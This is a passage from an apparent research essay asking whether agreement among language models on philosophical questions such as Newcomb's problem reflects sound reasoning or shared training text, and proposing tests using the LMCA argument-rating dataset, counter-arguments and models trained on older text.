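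On the earlier version of the dataset, which had 951 arguments, newer and larger models were usually better judges of arguments than older and smaller ones from the same company. The researchers had thought this trend might not hold, because training models to please users might make them worse judges. Letting models reason at length before answering made little difference, perhaps because developers mostly train that kind of reasoning on mathematics and code.

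Skill at judging arguments rises with general capability, so LMCA scores would correlate with agreement whether the cause was better reasoning or shared training. Researchers can distinguish the two by comparing models of equal general capability. If models that score higher on LMCA agree more with one another than those that score lower, the quality of their reasoning probably plays a part. If only general capability or overlapping training predicts agreement, shared training is the better explanation.

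Two features of LMCA could distort such a test: the ratings sometimes depend on the raters' own positions, and one person, Emery Cooper, rated nearly every argument. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that when an argument only expresses disagreement with a contested view, such as the view that one should take one box in Newcomb's problem, the rater must in effect decide the issue. A model that shared Cooper's views on decision theory might therefore score higher, so a test of agreement about Newcomb's problem should leave out the decision-theory arguments.

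A model might also do well by recognising style, since the weak arguments in the dataset are mostly model-written. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that, before further training, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6-27B gave 29 per cent of the worst model-written arguments a score of at least 0.9, compared with 10 per cent of equally bad human-written ones. After training on expert ratings, it gave none of them such a score. Its improvement persisted when the researchers reworded the arguments, so memorised wording cannot explain it, though some cue that survives rewording might.

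#### Counter-arguments

If models agree because they have found the truth, they should keep their answer when given a bad argument against it and change it when given a good one. If they agree only because the answer is the most common one in their training text, they should either abandon it under any fluent challenge or keep repeating it by rote whatever the argument.

Existing studies by Au and Noronha and by Nogueira and colleagues recorded whether each model gave up its own position under pressure. Neither reports whether models that agreed beforehand still agreed afterwards. If every model gave way to the same argument, each would have been unstable, but the group would still agree on a new answer.

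A better test would give each model the case for taking one box in half its runs and the case for taking both boxes in the other half, using arguments of known quality. LMCA's expert ratings could supply that quality measure. If models ended with the same answer whichever case they heard, and only the arguments that experts rated highly moved them, this would suggest that they respond to reasons. If they instead adopted whichever answer they had last heard defended, however weak the argument, their initial agreement would be weak evidence of truth. The arguments should be written after the models' training ended, because training may have taught every model the same reply to well-known ones.

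#### Different and older text

Training models on text with different opinions would test the shared-text explanation most directly. A developer could remove philosophical discussion from one model's training text, or give one model the arguments for only one side. If the models still reached the same answer, something other than the text would have to be responsible. Training them on separate documents is not enough, because the collections that Ceron and colleagues compared did not overlap but still contained nearly identical political opinions.

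Talkie, a model trained only on text published before 1931, was the one exception to the shared lean on The Economist's map of values. We would expect this if the other models agree because they all learned from modern text. But a moral realist could reply that writers before 1931 had not yet heard many of the arguments for tolerance, so a model trained only on their work would lack evidence for modern values as well as exposure to modern fashion.

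Newcomb's problem would make a cleaner case because it dates only from 1960. A model trained only on text from before then could not have absorbed LessWrong's verdict or the specialists'. If several such models understood the problem and took one box, that would be much better evidence for one-boxing than the same answer from today's models. However, there is less text from that period, so a model trained on it may be too weak to follow the problem, as the weakest models of 2022 were with philosophical zombies. On moral questions, even agreement between such models and modern ones would not answer Street's argument, because people with the same evolved tendencies wrote both sets of training text.
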